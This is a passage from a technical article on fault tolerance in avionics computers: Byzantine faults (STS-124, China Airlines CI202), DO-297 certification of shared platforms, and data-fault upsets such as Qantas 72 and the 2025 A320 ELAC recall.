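At 12:12 GMT on 13 May 2008, technicians were loading fuel into the Space Shuttle Discovery for mission STS-124 when one of its four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later, a second computer disagreed with all the others. During troubleshooting, the remaining two also disagreed with each other, so no two computers agreed, even though none of the four was faulty.

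NASA traces the fault to a multiplexer/demultiplexer called FA2, which gathers data and sends them to all four computers over a shared bus. A diode in its bus interface had cracked through. The crack interrupted the current path, so the diode acted as a capacitor and the first bits of each message were too weak. Computer 4 apparently had the least sensitive receiver and missed them first. As the crack widened, the signal deteriorated, and computer 2 began to miss bits as well. FA2 repeated the bad messages 25 times per second, or about 75 times between the first and second splits.

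Reports from the time support the outline. NASASpaceflight's *ISS is GO for STS-124 pending Soyuz latest* (2008) describes a 2-1-1 split that morning and a plan to replace a card in FA2. NASASpaceflight's *STS-124* (2008) later reported that managers had approved the replacement and that engineers believed the card was to blame. Neither report covers the crack. The evidence for it comes from NASA's page and Driscoll's slides, which share so much wording that they amount to one account. That account is detailed, with photographs of the diode and recordings of the signals, and a weakening signal explains why the computers dropped out one at a time.

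The shuttle was on its launch pad, so nobody was in immediate danger, but the diode could just as easily have cracked in flight. Driscoll doubts that switching to the shuttle's backup, which ran different software, would have helped.

Four computers are enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault. According to NASA, the shuttle's four computers failed to do so because the shuttle's designers had not written the fault-handling algorithms for this case. An earlier incident in a laboratory had exposed the same weakness. A technician had fitted resistors of the wrong value at the end of a data bus, and reflected signals created a standing wave. Two computers happened to be connected where the wave was strong and two where it was weak, so the computers split two against two.

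Driscoll concludes that when a system responds to disagreement by voting computers out, a Byzantine fault can make it exclude healthy computers one after another. He prefers self-checking pairs, like the SAFEbus interface units in AIMS, because each pair takes only itself offline.

Partitioning would not have changed the outcome, because the shuttle's computers were separate machines and the fault reached them over the data bus they were supposed to use.

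### Disagreement without a broken part

The best-known recent case in flight is China Airlines flight CI202, an Airbus A330 that landed at Taipei's Songshan Airport on 14 June 2020. All three primary flight control computers shut down at touchdown. The spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers stopped working, and the pilots braked manually. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, confirms in its notice *Serious incident to the Airbus A330 registered B-18302 operated by China Airlines* that the aircraft stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. None of the 87 people on board was hurt.

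Each of these computers has one channel that calculates commands and another that monitors them, and it shuts down if their results differ by more than a set threshold. According to the Taiwanese investigation's findings, reproduced in the Aviation Safety Network's online database, the two channels were unusually far out of step while the pilot was moving the rudder pedals, so they calculated different rudder commands. The first computer shut down and control passed to the second and then the third, whose channels were out of step in the same way.

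Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, argues that this was the Byzantine generals problem. Driscoll agrees and says a colleague found an earlier Byzantine failure among the same A330 components, in a report whose authors had not recognised it. Driscoll expected the official fixes to make a repeat less likely but not to remove the underlying problem.

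This was a Byzantine fault only in a loose sense, because no faulty node sent conflicting messages. Two healthy channels read a moving pedal at different times, and all three computers had the same weakness. Byzantine fault theory still suggests a remedy, which is for the channels to agree on one pedal reading before calculating the rudder command. The difference in timing would then have mattered much less.

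In *Another instance of the Byzantine Generals problem?*, Daniels (2023) interprets an Airbus A320 incident as a variant of that problem. The crew selected reverse thrust on landing and then decided to take off again. According to Airbus, the two engines' computers determined at slightly different moments whether the aircraft was on the ground. This timing difference, combined with a bounce, left one engine at idle with its reverser deployed.

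NASA's page describes how a common safeguard can cause the same kind of split. A mid-value selector takes three sensor readings and uses the middle one. Many also block any reading too far from the last value they selected and replace it with a default, such as zero. Suppose the limit is 1.0, two sensors read 5.95 and 4.05, and the third fluctuates around 5. One computer samples the third sensor at 5.1 and blocks 4.05 because it is more than 1.0 away. Another samples it at 4.9 and blocks 5.95 for the same reason. If the third sensor then settles at 5.0, the first computer selects 5.0 from 0, 5.0 and 5.95, while the second selects 4.05 from 0, 4.05 and 5.0. The computers now use different values even though every sensor is within its tolerance.

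### How common are they?

Many engineers have doubted that Byzantine faults happen in practice. In *The real Byzantine Generals* (2004), Driscoll, Hall and colleagues tried to dispel this doubt, and suggested that the story of treacherous generals might be one reason for it. Their 2003 paper includes a series of incidents that almost led to the grounding of a major fly-by-wire airliner type, according to RVS, a computing research group in Bielefeld, Germany. RVS's summary does not identify the type, which makes the case hard for outsiders to check.

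Driscoll argues that a designer's experience is poor evidence that such a fault can't happen. He estimates that a typical designer 20 years into a career has spent less than 5,000 hours working directly with real systems. By a standard statistical rule, seeing no failures in T hours shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/T. For 5,000 hours, that is 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 600,000 times the limit of one in a billion per hour.

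Field reports don't fill the gap. According to Driscoll, 90 per cent of failures are transient and so never lead to a unit's return. Repair staff see symptoms but rarely causes, and companies dislike publishing their failures.

This explains why reports would be scarce even if the faults were fairly common, but reports would also be scarce if the faults were rare. In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, Driscoll (2016) says he has seen three-way Byzantine failures happen several times a minute. That rate shows how often the fault can recur once it is present, not how many aircraft will ever have it. Many of the published cases also come from Driscoll and his colleagues, whose employer built protection against these faults into AIMS. Others have corroborated the shuttle and TTP/C cases well enough to establish that the faults are real, but there is no reliable estimate of how often they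 occur.

Designers can justify protecting against Byzantine faults without knowing how often they occur. Suppose a system has ten units that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and that any Byzantine failure would be catastrophic. Together the units fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, so no more than one failure in 100,000 may be Byzantine if the system is to meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. To show this with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 diagnosed failures, none of them Byzantine. For functions whose loss would be catastrophic, it seems easier to build in the protection than to prove that it is unnecessary.

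Protecting against Byzantine faults takes many processors and a lot of computing time, which is still a serious objection. RVS suggests this was one reason practitioners were slow to take the problem seriously. It expects practical solutions to be incomplete, so engineers have to work out where protection is most worthwhile. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, also says a guaranteed solution takes a lot of computation, but notes that some network designs make the faults less likely to cause trouble. For less critical functions, a central guardian or a self-checking pair may be a reasonable compromise.

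Byzantine fault tolerance also adds delay, because the computers normally have to agree on their sensor data before they can use it. Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues report in *IGOR* that spacecraft and aircraft commonly use Byzantine-tolerant computers, but that this delay makes control less precise. They propose starting the calculations before the computers have finished agreeing on the inputs.

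## DO-297 and the certification of shared platforms, from 2005

Compliance with ARINC 653 does not ensure robust partitioning. ARINC warns of this in the standard's fifth supplement, in a passage quoted by Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools for avionics. ARINC adds that the standard neither gives the complete requirements for partitioning nor explains how to implement it. Someone therefore has to decide what evidence is enough and which company must supply it.

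RTCA addressed this in DO-297, a guide to developing and certifying IMA systems, published on 8 November 2005. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the equivalent ED-124 in 2007. According to Krodel and Romanski's 2008 study for the FAA, *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations*, the existing software guidance, DO-178B, assumed separate computers. With separate computers, integration meant little more than compiling, linking and loading a program. On a shared platform, programs from several companies have to work together on another company's hardware.

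### Roles and tasks

DO-297 defines six roles. Platform and module suppliers provide the hardware and core software, including the operating system. Application suppliers write the hosted applications. The system integrator combines the platform and applications and allocates the shared resources. The certification applicant, often the aircraft manufacturer, seeks approval from the certification authority, such as the FAA. A maintenance organisation looks after the system in service. One company may take several of these roles.

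A supplier can often meet only part of an objective. For example, a kernel supplier can show that the timer stops a partition at the end of its window, but not that the window is long enough for an application that doesn't exist yet. Krodel and Romanski therefore recommend that each company document its assumptions, its product's limitations and the work it leaves to others.

DO-297 also divides the work into six tasks. In the table, a module is a piece of hardware or software that provides resources to applications. A platform is one or more modules that can run at least one application.

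| Task | Subject | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Module or platform | Develop partitioning, health monitoring and other shared services, and document them for users |
| 2 | Application | Establish what resources the application needs and check that it respects the platform's conditions of use |
| 3 | IMA system | Check the whole set of applications and the allocation of resources |
| 4 | Aircraft | Install the system and integrate it with the rest of the aircraft |
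| 5 | Changes | Manage changes to accepted modules or applications |
| 6 | Reuse | Use accepted modules or applications in another project |

Acceptance means the authority acknowledges that a module, application or system meets its defined requirements. With incremental acceptance, the applicant earns credit for each completed task, so the authority needn't examine all the evidence again at the end. Under the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (AC 20-170, 2013), the agency accepts an application only after it has accepted the modules on which the application depends, and a system only after it has accepted all the system's applications.

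### Adding one application

Incremental acceptance depends partly on a module's usage domain, an exhaustive list of the conditions that users must meet for the module to perform as documented. These can include configuration settings, rules for software, and limits on temperature or vibration.

An IMA system is composable if adding an application does not invalidate any verified requirement of the applications already there. This condition is weaker than the Collins gold standard, which requires an application to behave the same whatever the other applications do. A composable system can allow small changes in timing, as long as every application still meets its requirements.

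In the earlier example, the displays, flight management and maintenance use 95 ms of every 100 ms frame on one computer. A supplier now offers a fuel management application that needs one 4 ms window per frame and sends messages over the aircraft's AFDX network. These numbers are also invented.

Task 1 is already complete. The platform supplier has tested the memory protection, timer and health monitor, and the usage domain requires integrators to allow 0.1 ms for each switch between partitions. These tests cover any application that stays within the usage domain, so nobody has to repeat them for fuel management.

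In Task 2, the supplier runs the fuel management program alone on the platform, with stubs in place of the other applications. The program has the same window, memory and ports it will have in the aircraft. The tests check that it calculates the fuel quantity correctly, finishes within 4 ms and stays within its memory allowance.

In Task 3, the integrator loads all four applications and first confirms that each still has the settings used in its own tests. The frame now contains five windows, so the total is

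95 + 4 + 5 × 0.1 = 99.5 ms

This fits, and the displays keep their old windows, memory and ports, so if partitioning is robust, the integrator doesn't have to repeat the tests of what they show. If fuel management needed 5 ms, the total would be 100.5 ms, and the integrator would have to shorten another application's window and repeat at least that application's timing tests.

The integrator still has to do the network calculation, because the new messages share a queue with existing ones. In the earlier AFDX example, 50 virtual links shared a cable, and a frame could take up to 980 µs to pass through the switch. Suppose the displays need their data to pass through within 1,000 µs. If fuel management adds a 51st link of the same size, the maximum rises to 997.6 µs, which still meets the requirement. A 52nd link would raise it to 1,015.2 µs and break the requirement, even if that link stayed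 within its bandwidth limit and its application had passed all its own tests. Krodel and Romanski therefore call for new measurements of bus traffic, processor load and contention once several applications share the platform.

Task 4 connects the system to the real fuel sensors and the rest of the aircraft. This work is much the same as on a federated aircraft.

The savings grow with the number of applications. Suppose a computer will host ten applications with 500 tests each, and the integrator adds them one at a time. Repeating every installed application's tests after each addition would take 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 27,500 test runs. Testing each application once would take 5,000, plus the checks on shared resources.

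The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) and the FAA's 2026 draft *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* let applicants verify applications independently by relying on the platform's robust partitioning and resource management. Both reject reading one passage in DO-297 as a requirement for integration tests with the full set of applications. The justification for omitting those tests is therefore only as strong as the evidence for partitioning. Krodel and Romanski warn that if integration reveals a scheduling fault in an accepted operating system, the operating system may lose its acceptance credit altogether.

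### Evidence for robust partitioning

In its draft, the FAA asks for functions to be isolated from and independent of one another to a degree equivalent to a federated design, as EASA already did in 2018. This makes Rushby's comparison with separate computers an aim of certification. Both agencies base isolation on three "pillars": allocating shared resources so that applications don't interfere with one another, robust partitioning, and fault containment. Robust partitioning has to hold in all circumstances, including hardware failures, design errors and anomalous behaviour.

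The evidence starts with an analysis of everything the applications share. Krodel and Romanski recommend using the aircraft's safety assessment to determine what protection each application needs in memory, time, communication and interfaces. Engineers then look for ways each protection could fail. They have to consider caches, queues and processor registers as well as main memory, along with interrupts, scheduling and hardware failures.

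Engineers also trace which applications depend on each shared resource. They might find, for example, that the main displays and their backup rely on the same clock, so a single clock failure could stop both.

The FAA lists such common-mode faults among its concerns, and perfect partitioning would not remove them. On a federated aircraft, the autopilot and the displays might use different processors, so a design fault in one type would affect only one function. If both functions run on identical shared modules, the same fault could stop both, and spare modules of the same type would not help. Krodel and Romanski note that designers may have to restrict how they configure the system to prevent this. Designers could, for instance, put a critical function's backup on a different type of computer.

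Tests also have to include applications that misbehave, because well-behaved ones stay within their boundaries without enforcement and so show little about whether the platform can contain a design error. Krodel and Romanski call for robustness tests and fault-response tests, including tests that use knowledge of the scheduler's internal design. A tester might load a program that loops forever, writes outside its memory or floods its ports, then check whether the other partitions' data and timing remain within their limits.

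Rapita Systems describes a subtler fault, in which a partition starts a direct memory access transfer near the end of its window and the transfer continues into the next partition's window. The processor switches partitions on time, but the next program may still run slowly because the transfer competes with it for memory. A test program could imitate this fault by starting the largest possible transfer just before its window ends, while the tester measures the delay.

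Passing these tests shows only that the platform contained the kinds of misbehaviour that the testers tried. The testers choose those kinds from the analysis of shared resources, so if the analysis overlooks a resource, the tests may miss it too.

### Certifying the configuration tables

The FAA lists improper configuration among its concerns, and both agencies tell applicants to treat configuration data like any other part of the software. The data must have the same assurance level as the component that uses them.

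Krodel and Romanski say that the shared parts of a platform should meet the level required by the most severe failure they could cause. If a computer runs Level A displays and a Level D maintenance program, its kernel has to be Level A, and so do the memory tables the kernel reads. That includes the entries for the maintenance program, because a mistake there could let it write to the displays' memory.

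Engineers often generate or check these tables with software tools, which may contain errors too. A tool needs qualification, meaning evidence that it is fit for purpose, if it could introduce or miss an error that nothing else would detect. Qualification has five levels, and the first is the most demanding. A tool that generates Level A configuration data needs the first level. A tool that only checks the data needs the fifth, or the fourth if the applicant uses its results to justify reducing other checks or development work.

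A checking tool is therefore cheaper to qualify than a generating tool, which supports Krodel's earlier advice to check the tables independently. But the two tools must differ enough not to share the same errors. If both implement a rule about overlapping memory incorrectly in the same way, the checker will not detect the generator's error.

### How the authorities grant credit

An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply with the regulations, and applicants may propose another. The FAA's *Guidance for Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) that Implement TSO-C153 Authorized Hardware Elements* (2003) preceded DO-297 and dealt with systems that use authorised hardware. In 2010 the FAA replaced it with AC 20-170, which accepts DO-297 together with some additional guidance.

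Under AC 20-170, a company can request an optional letter recording the FAA's acceptance of a module or application, to make that component easier to reuse. The FAA issues a letter only for a component in an actual aircraft or engine project. Each letter covers one exact configuration, so any change to the component requires a new letter. The FAA does not issue these letters for whole IMA systems or their installation.

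EASA considers such letters incompatible with its legal system. It gives formal credit for a separate component only through a technical standard order authorisation, which approves an article against a minimum standard. An applicant can still reuse evidence from an earlier aircraft, but must show that the evidence suits the new one.

The FAA's draft revision, AC 20-170A, follows EASA's text closely and ties formal credit to these authorisations. One type covers a platform and gives credit for Task 1. Another covers a platform and its applications and can give credit for Tasks 1 to 3. If the authorised product is "open", a company can add an application later, but must show that the addition does not impair resource allocation, partitioning or health monitoring. A "closed" product allows no further IMA development, so certifying it resembles certifying conventional equipment. Both agencies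 consider DO-297's cybersecurity guidance inadequate and refer applicants to other standards.

The FAA issued the draft on 4 May 2026 and asked for comments by 29 May, according to *Final Documents/Your Two Cents* (2026), a list of official publications from ARSA, a repair industry association. By late November, the FAA no longer listed the draft in *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*. Its removal is expected after a comment period ends and does not mean that the FAA has adopted it. The agency does not appear to have published a final version by then.

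### Can approved parts add up to an approved whole?

Rushby argued in 2001 that engineers could not certify a component wholly apart from its aircraft. In a related warning, the FAA and EASA say that parts developed and verified separately may not behave as intended once they are integrated.

The agencies still hold the applicant responsible for integration, however much certification credit the components already have. The applicant has to show that each component's installation is consistent with its function, interfaces, usage domain and limitations. An authorisation alone does not establish that a platform is technically adequate for a particular system.

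This ensures that someone is responsible for the whole system as well as for each supplier's part. It works well for resources the applicant can add up, such as processor time, memory and bandwidth. The calculation for the 52nd network link would reveal that problem before the aircraft flew.

The usage domain works less well for interactions that nobody has identified. A platform supplier can include a condition only if it knows that the condition matters. If it overlooks the effect of long memory transfers, an application can meet every listed condition and still slow other applications. The applicant may know less about the platform's internal design than the supplier does, and so may not notice the omission. Multicore processors create more such interactions, and the FAA covers these processors separately in AC 20-193.

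Some of these problems will emerge only after acceptance, so companies need to share what they learn. In the draft, the FAA asks applicants to assess each open problem report on a shared resource for its effect on every function that uses the resource. Krodel and Romanski point out that the companies may each use a different reporting system. Without an agreement between them, application suppliers may not learn of a kernel fault that another supplier finds.

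The agencies also make an exception for functional coupling, in which applications affect one another through their intended functions. The autopilot and autothrottle are coupled in this way. Their suppliers could each complete Task 2 using stubs, and the integrator could show that neither program disturbs the other's memory or processor time, but the two might still work against each other in turbulence. Engineers have to test them together with a realistic model of the aircraft, as they would if the programs ran on separate computers.

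## Wrong data through permitted channels: upsets and directives, 2005 to 2026

An application can stay within its allotted memory, time window and bandwidth and still send a wrong value to another application that depends on that value. Partitioning lets the value through, just as a data link between separate computers would.

The two best-documented cases involved physically separate units. On Malaysia Airlines flight 124 in 2005 and Qantas flight 72 in 2008, a sensor unit sent wrong values over its ordinary data links, and computers in other units used them to control the aircraft. No ARINC 653 partition failed on either flight. The cases are relevant because partitioning is meant to contain faults as well as separate units do.

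### Malaysia Airlines flight 124

An air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) calculates airspeed and altitude from air pressure, and the aircraft's orientation and movement from gyroscopes and accelerometers. It supplies these values to the flight control computers, the autopilot and the flight management system. The Boeing 777 relies on one main ADIRU with many redundant components. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), lists six accelerometers, six gyroscopes, four processors and three power supplies, with physical and electrical separation between them. A backup unit has four more accelerometers and four more gyroscopes.

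On 13 June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed in the ADIRU of a Malaysia Airlines 777. Failed accelerometers usually put out zero, but this one put out a high voltage, as if the aircraft were accelerating hard. The ADIRU's software detected the failure, stopped using the accelerometer and recorded a maintenance message. The pilots saw no warning, because the group of parts still had enough spares after one failure. A processor failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005, but each was the first failure in its own group, so the pilots again saw no warning. Boeing told the investigators that airlines decided when to replace a unit in this condition for economic rather than safety reasons.

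The software also had an error that took effect only after the aircraft's power was switched off and on again. The aircraft had a stored record of the failed accelerometer, but the ADIRU's start-up routine did not check it, so the part of the program that chose sensors for the flight controls no longer treated accelerometer 5 as faulty. This did no harm until another accelerometer failed.

On 1 August 2005, as the aircraft climbed through about 38,000 feet on its way from Perth to Kuala Lumpur, accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded it but brought accelerometer 5 back into use. The upset began about a second later. The false accelerations went to the flight control computers and the autopilot, while the ADIRU's position and groundspeed remained correct.

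The pilots' displays indicated that the aircraft was close to both its maximum speed and a stall. The nose rose and the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, while its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The autothrottle then added power, so the captain pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The nose rose again and the aircraft climbed another 2,000 feet.

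On the way back to Perth, the captain tried the left autopilot and then the right. Each time, the aircraft banked right and its nose dropped. Changing autopilots presumably made no difference because both used the same ADIRU. At 3,000 feet the autothrottle added power again in response to a false low airspeed. The pilots had pressed its disconnect switches but left its arming switches on, which allowed it to re-engage. They landed safely, and the ATSB recorded no injuries.

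The separation inside the ADIRU worked, since neither failed accelerometer damaged any other part. But the unit used readings it should have rejected, and it sent the resulting wrong data out through a permitted channel.

The ATSB concluded that a check in the flight control computers had prevented a worse upset. The computers compared the ADIRU's accelerations with those from the backup unit and used a middle value, which smoothed out the false readings. Analysis during development had indicated that the ADIRU could never produce the outputs this check guarded against, and Boeing had kept the check despite considering it unnecessary.

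Testers had checked the ADIRU against its specification, but no test combined an accelerometer stuck at a high value, a restart and a second failure. Two accelerometers had failed in four other units of the same type without producing false output, so the sequence required the high reading. The error was in every version of the software. In version 3, other functions happened to suppress its effect, but a change to them in version 4, released in December 1998, exposed it again. Four weeks after the flight, the FAA ordered airlines to go back to version 3. The manufacturer later released version 8, which it tested by making several internal parts fail and then cycling the power.

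Johnson and Holloway warn in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* that software that works around a broken part also hides the failure. It keeps the aircraft flying and spares the pilots some work, but the aircraft may gradually lose its safety margin without its pilots or mechanics noticing. When a later failure uses up the last of that margin, the pilots face a problem they haven't been trained to handle. Boeing's other aircraft had a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the 777 had none because its designers expected the ADIRU to switch away from bad data by itself.

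The masking was incomplete, because mechanics could read the maintenance message for four years, but the rules let the airline leave the unit in place. A stricter replacement rule would probably have prevented the upset even with the software error. Johnson and Holloway credit the backup unit with helping to limit the consequences, and they don't argue against redundancy.

### Qantas flight 72

The Airbus A330 has three ADIRUs, each with its own angle of attack sensor. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wings meet the air. If it becomes too large, the wings stall, so the flight control computers push the nose down automatically. With three sources, the computers should be able to identify one that is wrong.

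On 7 October 2008, ADIRU 1 on a flight from Singapore to Perth began to mix brief false values, or spikes, with its correct data. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit's processor had probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another, so a receiver might, for example, read an altitude as an angle. The other two ADIRUs worked normally throughout.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
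|---|---|
| 04:40:26 | ADIRU 1 begins to send spikes; the autopilot disconnects two seconds later |
| 04:42:27 | First pitch-down, to 8.4° below level; the aircraft descends 690 feet in 23 seconds |
| 04:45:08 | Second pitch-down, to 3.5° below level; the aircraft descends 400 feet in 15 seconds |
| 04:54:25 | The crew declare an emergency after learning of serious injuries |
| 05:32 | The aircraft lands at Learmonth, Western Australia |

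The flight data recorder registered −0.80 g during the first pitch-down. The reading is 1 g in level flight, and people would float at zero. At −0.80 g, anyone not wearing a seat belt accelerates towards the ceiling almost as fast as a dropped object accelerates towards the floor. The ATSB estimated that the rear of the cabin probably went beyond −1.2 g.

At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. Another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened when the first pitch-down began.

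#### How the spikes got past the check

For most measurements, the flight control computers used the median of the three ADIRUs' values. One false value can't move the median far if the other two agree. Airbus made an exception for angle of attack because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, the two sensors on the right could be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong too.

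The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with several protections. They compared all three sensors 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the median for more than a second, they ignored the air data from its ADIRU for the rest of the flight. If sensor 1 or 2 moved too far from the median, they also immediately held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. In normal operation, they limited how quickly the value could change.

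When the 1.2-second hold ended, the computer took the current average of sensors 1 and 2. For that one sample, it did not limit the change or check whether either sensor was far from the median. This was safe if a single spike had come and gone, or if sensor 1 had stayed wrong for more than a second, in which case the computer would already have replaced it with sensor 3. But if the first spike lasted less than a second and another was present when the hold ended, the computer accepted the second spike as a real reading.

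Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation. The table shows the sequence, with all angles in degrees.

| Time after the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0 seconds | 50.6 | 2.3 | 2.3, held |
| Between the spikes | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3, held |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6 | 2.3 | (50.6 + 2.3) / 2, or about 26 |
| About 1.6 seconds, as the second spike ended | 2.3 | 2.3 | Falling gradually from 26 |

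At 26°, the computer wrongly detected an imminent stall. Its stall protection moved the elevators by 4°, and a separate correction for a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6°. The limit on rapid changes then slowed the return to the correct value. The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

Averaging also helped the false reading pass a plausibility check. The computers would have switched to a mode without stall protection if the value had been above 30°. The false reading was 50.6°, but averaging it with a correct reading brought the value below that limit.

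Redundancy in the flight control computers did not help. Each of the three primary computers had two channels that checked each other. Different teams had written the two channels' software, but from the same specification, so both followed the same flawed rule. The channels sampled the sensors at slightly different moments, so they disagreed briefly during the first pitch-down. Computer 1 handed over control to computer 3, which soon had a similar disagreement and handed over to computer 2. Computer 2, still using data from ADIRU 1, commanded the second pitch-down.

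#### How rare was it?

The ATSB found three cases of this spike fault in over 128 million hours of ADIRU operation. The same unit had produced spikes in September 2006, and a unit on another Qantas A330 did so in December 2008. Only flight 72 pitched down because of the gap in the algorithm, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. That is a rate of

1 / 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

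The ATSB classed the outcome as hazardous rather than catastrophic because one of the corrections worked only at high speed and the other was slower to act near the ground. The certification rules allowed a probability of up to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for a hazardous failure. One event gives only a rough estimate of the actual rate, but it does not suggest that the A330 exceeded this limit, even though more than a hundred people were injured.

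Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had failed to reveal the problem during development in 1991 and 1992. Airbus had considered step changes, steady drifts and single spikes, but had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. It redesigned the algorithm after the accident. The ADIRU's manufacturer agreed to improve the unit's self-tests, although nobody had established what triggered the fault.

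### Faults that appear after days of continuous power

A shared platform can also interfere with the checks that protect applications from bad data. Airliners often stay powered for weeks, and some software faults appear only after that long.

The Boeing 787 runs many of its functions on a shared platform called the common core system. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) warned that after 51 days of continuous power, this system might lose its stale-data monitoring, which detects messages that are too old to use. The FAA was concerned about an undetected loss of this monitoring combined with the failure of a network switch.

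Losing the check alone might make no visible difference, because fresh messages would still arrive. If a switch then failed, the displays could keep showing the last airspeed or altitude they had received, with no sign that it was old. According to a press report republished by the International Federation of Airworthiness, the affected data also include attitude and engine readings, and the stall and overspeed warnings could stop working. This is the kind of masked failure Johnson and Holloway describe, since the loss of the check may go unnoticed until the aircraft needs it.

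The FAA required airlines to switch the aircraft's power off and on at intervals, each time before it had been on continuously for 51 days. This clears the fault but does not correct the software, so the measure works only if someone tracks how long the power has been on.

The Airbus A350 had a much shorter limit. EASA's *AD 2017-0129R1* (2019) followed flights on which some avionics systems had lost communication with the network. Analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power, or just over six days. The directive's title mentions an internal timer, and 149 hours is very close to 2²⁹ milliseconds, so the timer may have reached its maximum value. Airlines had to reset the timer by cycling the power. EASA first issued the order in July 2017, and the 2019 revision exempted aircraft built with two particular modifications.

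EASA's *AD 2017-0209R1* covers the same fault on the A380. Operators had reported effects ranging from reduced redundancy to the complete loss of a function hosted on the shared modules. Partitioning could not prevent this, because the fault was in the platform beneath the partitions. The fault was easier to notice than the 787's because a receiver can detect when messages stop.

Faults of this kind can also defeat separate units if they all run the same software and start at the same time. The FAA cited a report that the 787's three flight control modules might all reset simultaneously after 22 days of continuous power, and its 2016 directive required a power cycle at least every 21 days, according to AVweb's *Dreamliner Reset AD Issued*.

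An earlier order, from the FAA (2015), concerned the units that control the 787's generators. After 248 days, a counter in each unit would overflow and put the unit into a failsafe mode. As AVweb's *FAA Mandates 787 Electrical Reboots* explains, four main units that had started together would also fail together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power. The interval fits a common type of counter, which can count up to 2³¹. If it counts hundredths of a second, it overflows after

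2³¹ / (100 × 60 × 60 × 24) ≈ 248.6 days

Four units started together would give no protection on the 249th day, however reliable each was during the first 248. Starting them on different days would have prevented them from failing together. In 2018 the FAA replaced the power-cycling requirement with an order to install new software.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It was flying from Cancún to Newark with 124 people on board. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that reproduces US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records, the aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

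The A320's elevator aileron computers (ELACs) are dedicated flight control computers. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, identified ELAC 2 as the cause of the upset. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the pitch-down probably occurred as control switched from one ELAC to another and lasted four to five seconds, until the autopilot corrected it.

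On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to flight controls. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* reports that about 6,000 aircraft were affected, roughly half of the A320 family in service. They had a recent version of the ELAC software, L104, which Airbus had developed to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to act before the next flight, in most cases by going back to the previous version, L103+. According to AeroMorning, this took about three hours per aircraft.

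The published evidence for radiation is indirect. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article by a Belgian solar research centre, reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all but a bit flip caused by a high-energy particle. This method could miss a cause that the engineers did not think to test. The Sun was not producing a burst of high-energy protons on 30 October, so SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely than solar radiation.

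SIDC also contrasts the incident with Qantas flight 72, where it says the ATSB thought a bit flip extremely unlikely. In fact, the ATSB considered several other triggers unlikely but had too little evidence to determine whether a particle had struck the ADIRU's processor.

Bit flips are common enough that flight software has to tolerate them. SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of memory at cruising altitude at the peak of a solar storm on 11 November 2025. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have an error about every 17 hours. Most would do no harm, because they would hit unused memory or data that the program was about to overwrite.

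Dewi Daniels, a software engineer who wrote about the A330's braking failure at Taipei, describes the usual defences against upsets in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Memory with error-correcting codes can repair many flipped bits, but doesn't protect the processor's own registers and cache. The main defence is to have several channels do the same calculation and compare their results. Daniels and colleagues added a software defence to the A380's landing gear by storing three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the program could restore it from the others.

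Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that other channels did not check, and that the software lacked protection such as triple copies. This would explain why a software update could make the same hardware more vulnerable, but he acknowledges that he is guessing, because Airbus had released no further details.

The NTSB investigation was still open in May 2026, according to Daniels. In July, EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order. It continued to bar L104 from the affected aircraft but allowed other suitable versions as well as L103+. Based on Airbus's preliminary assessment, EASA still described an ELAC malfunction as only a "possible contributing factor". It warned that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural strength, which justified a recall before the cause was established.

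### What a receiver can check

The receiving function, or one that prepares data for it, must check whether a value is plausible, because plausibility depends on what the value represents and how the aircraft is flying.

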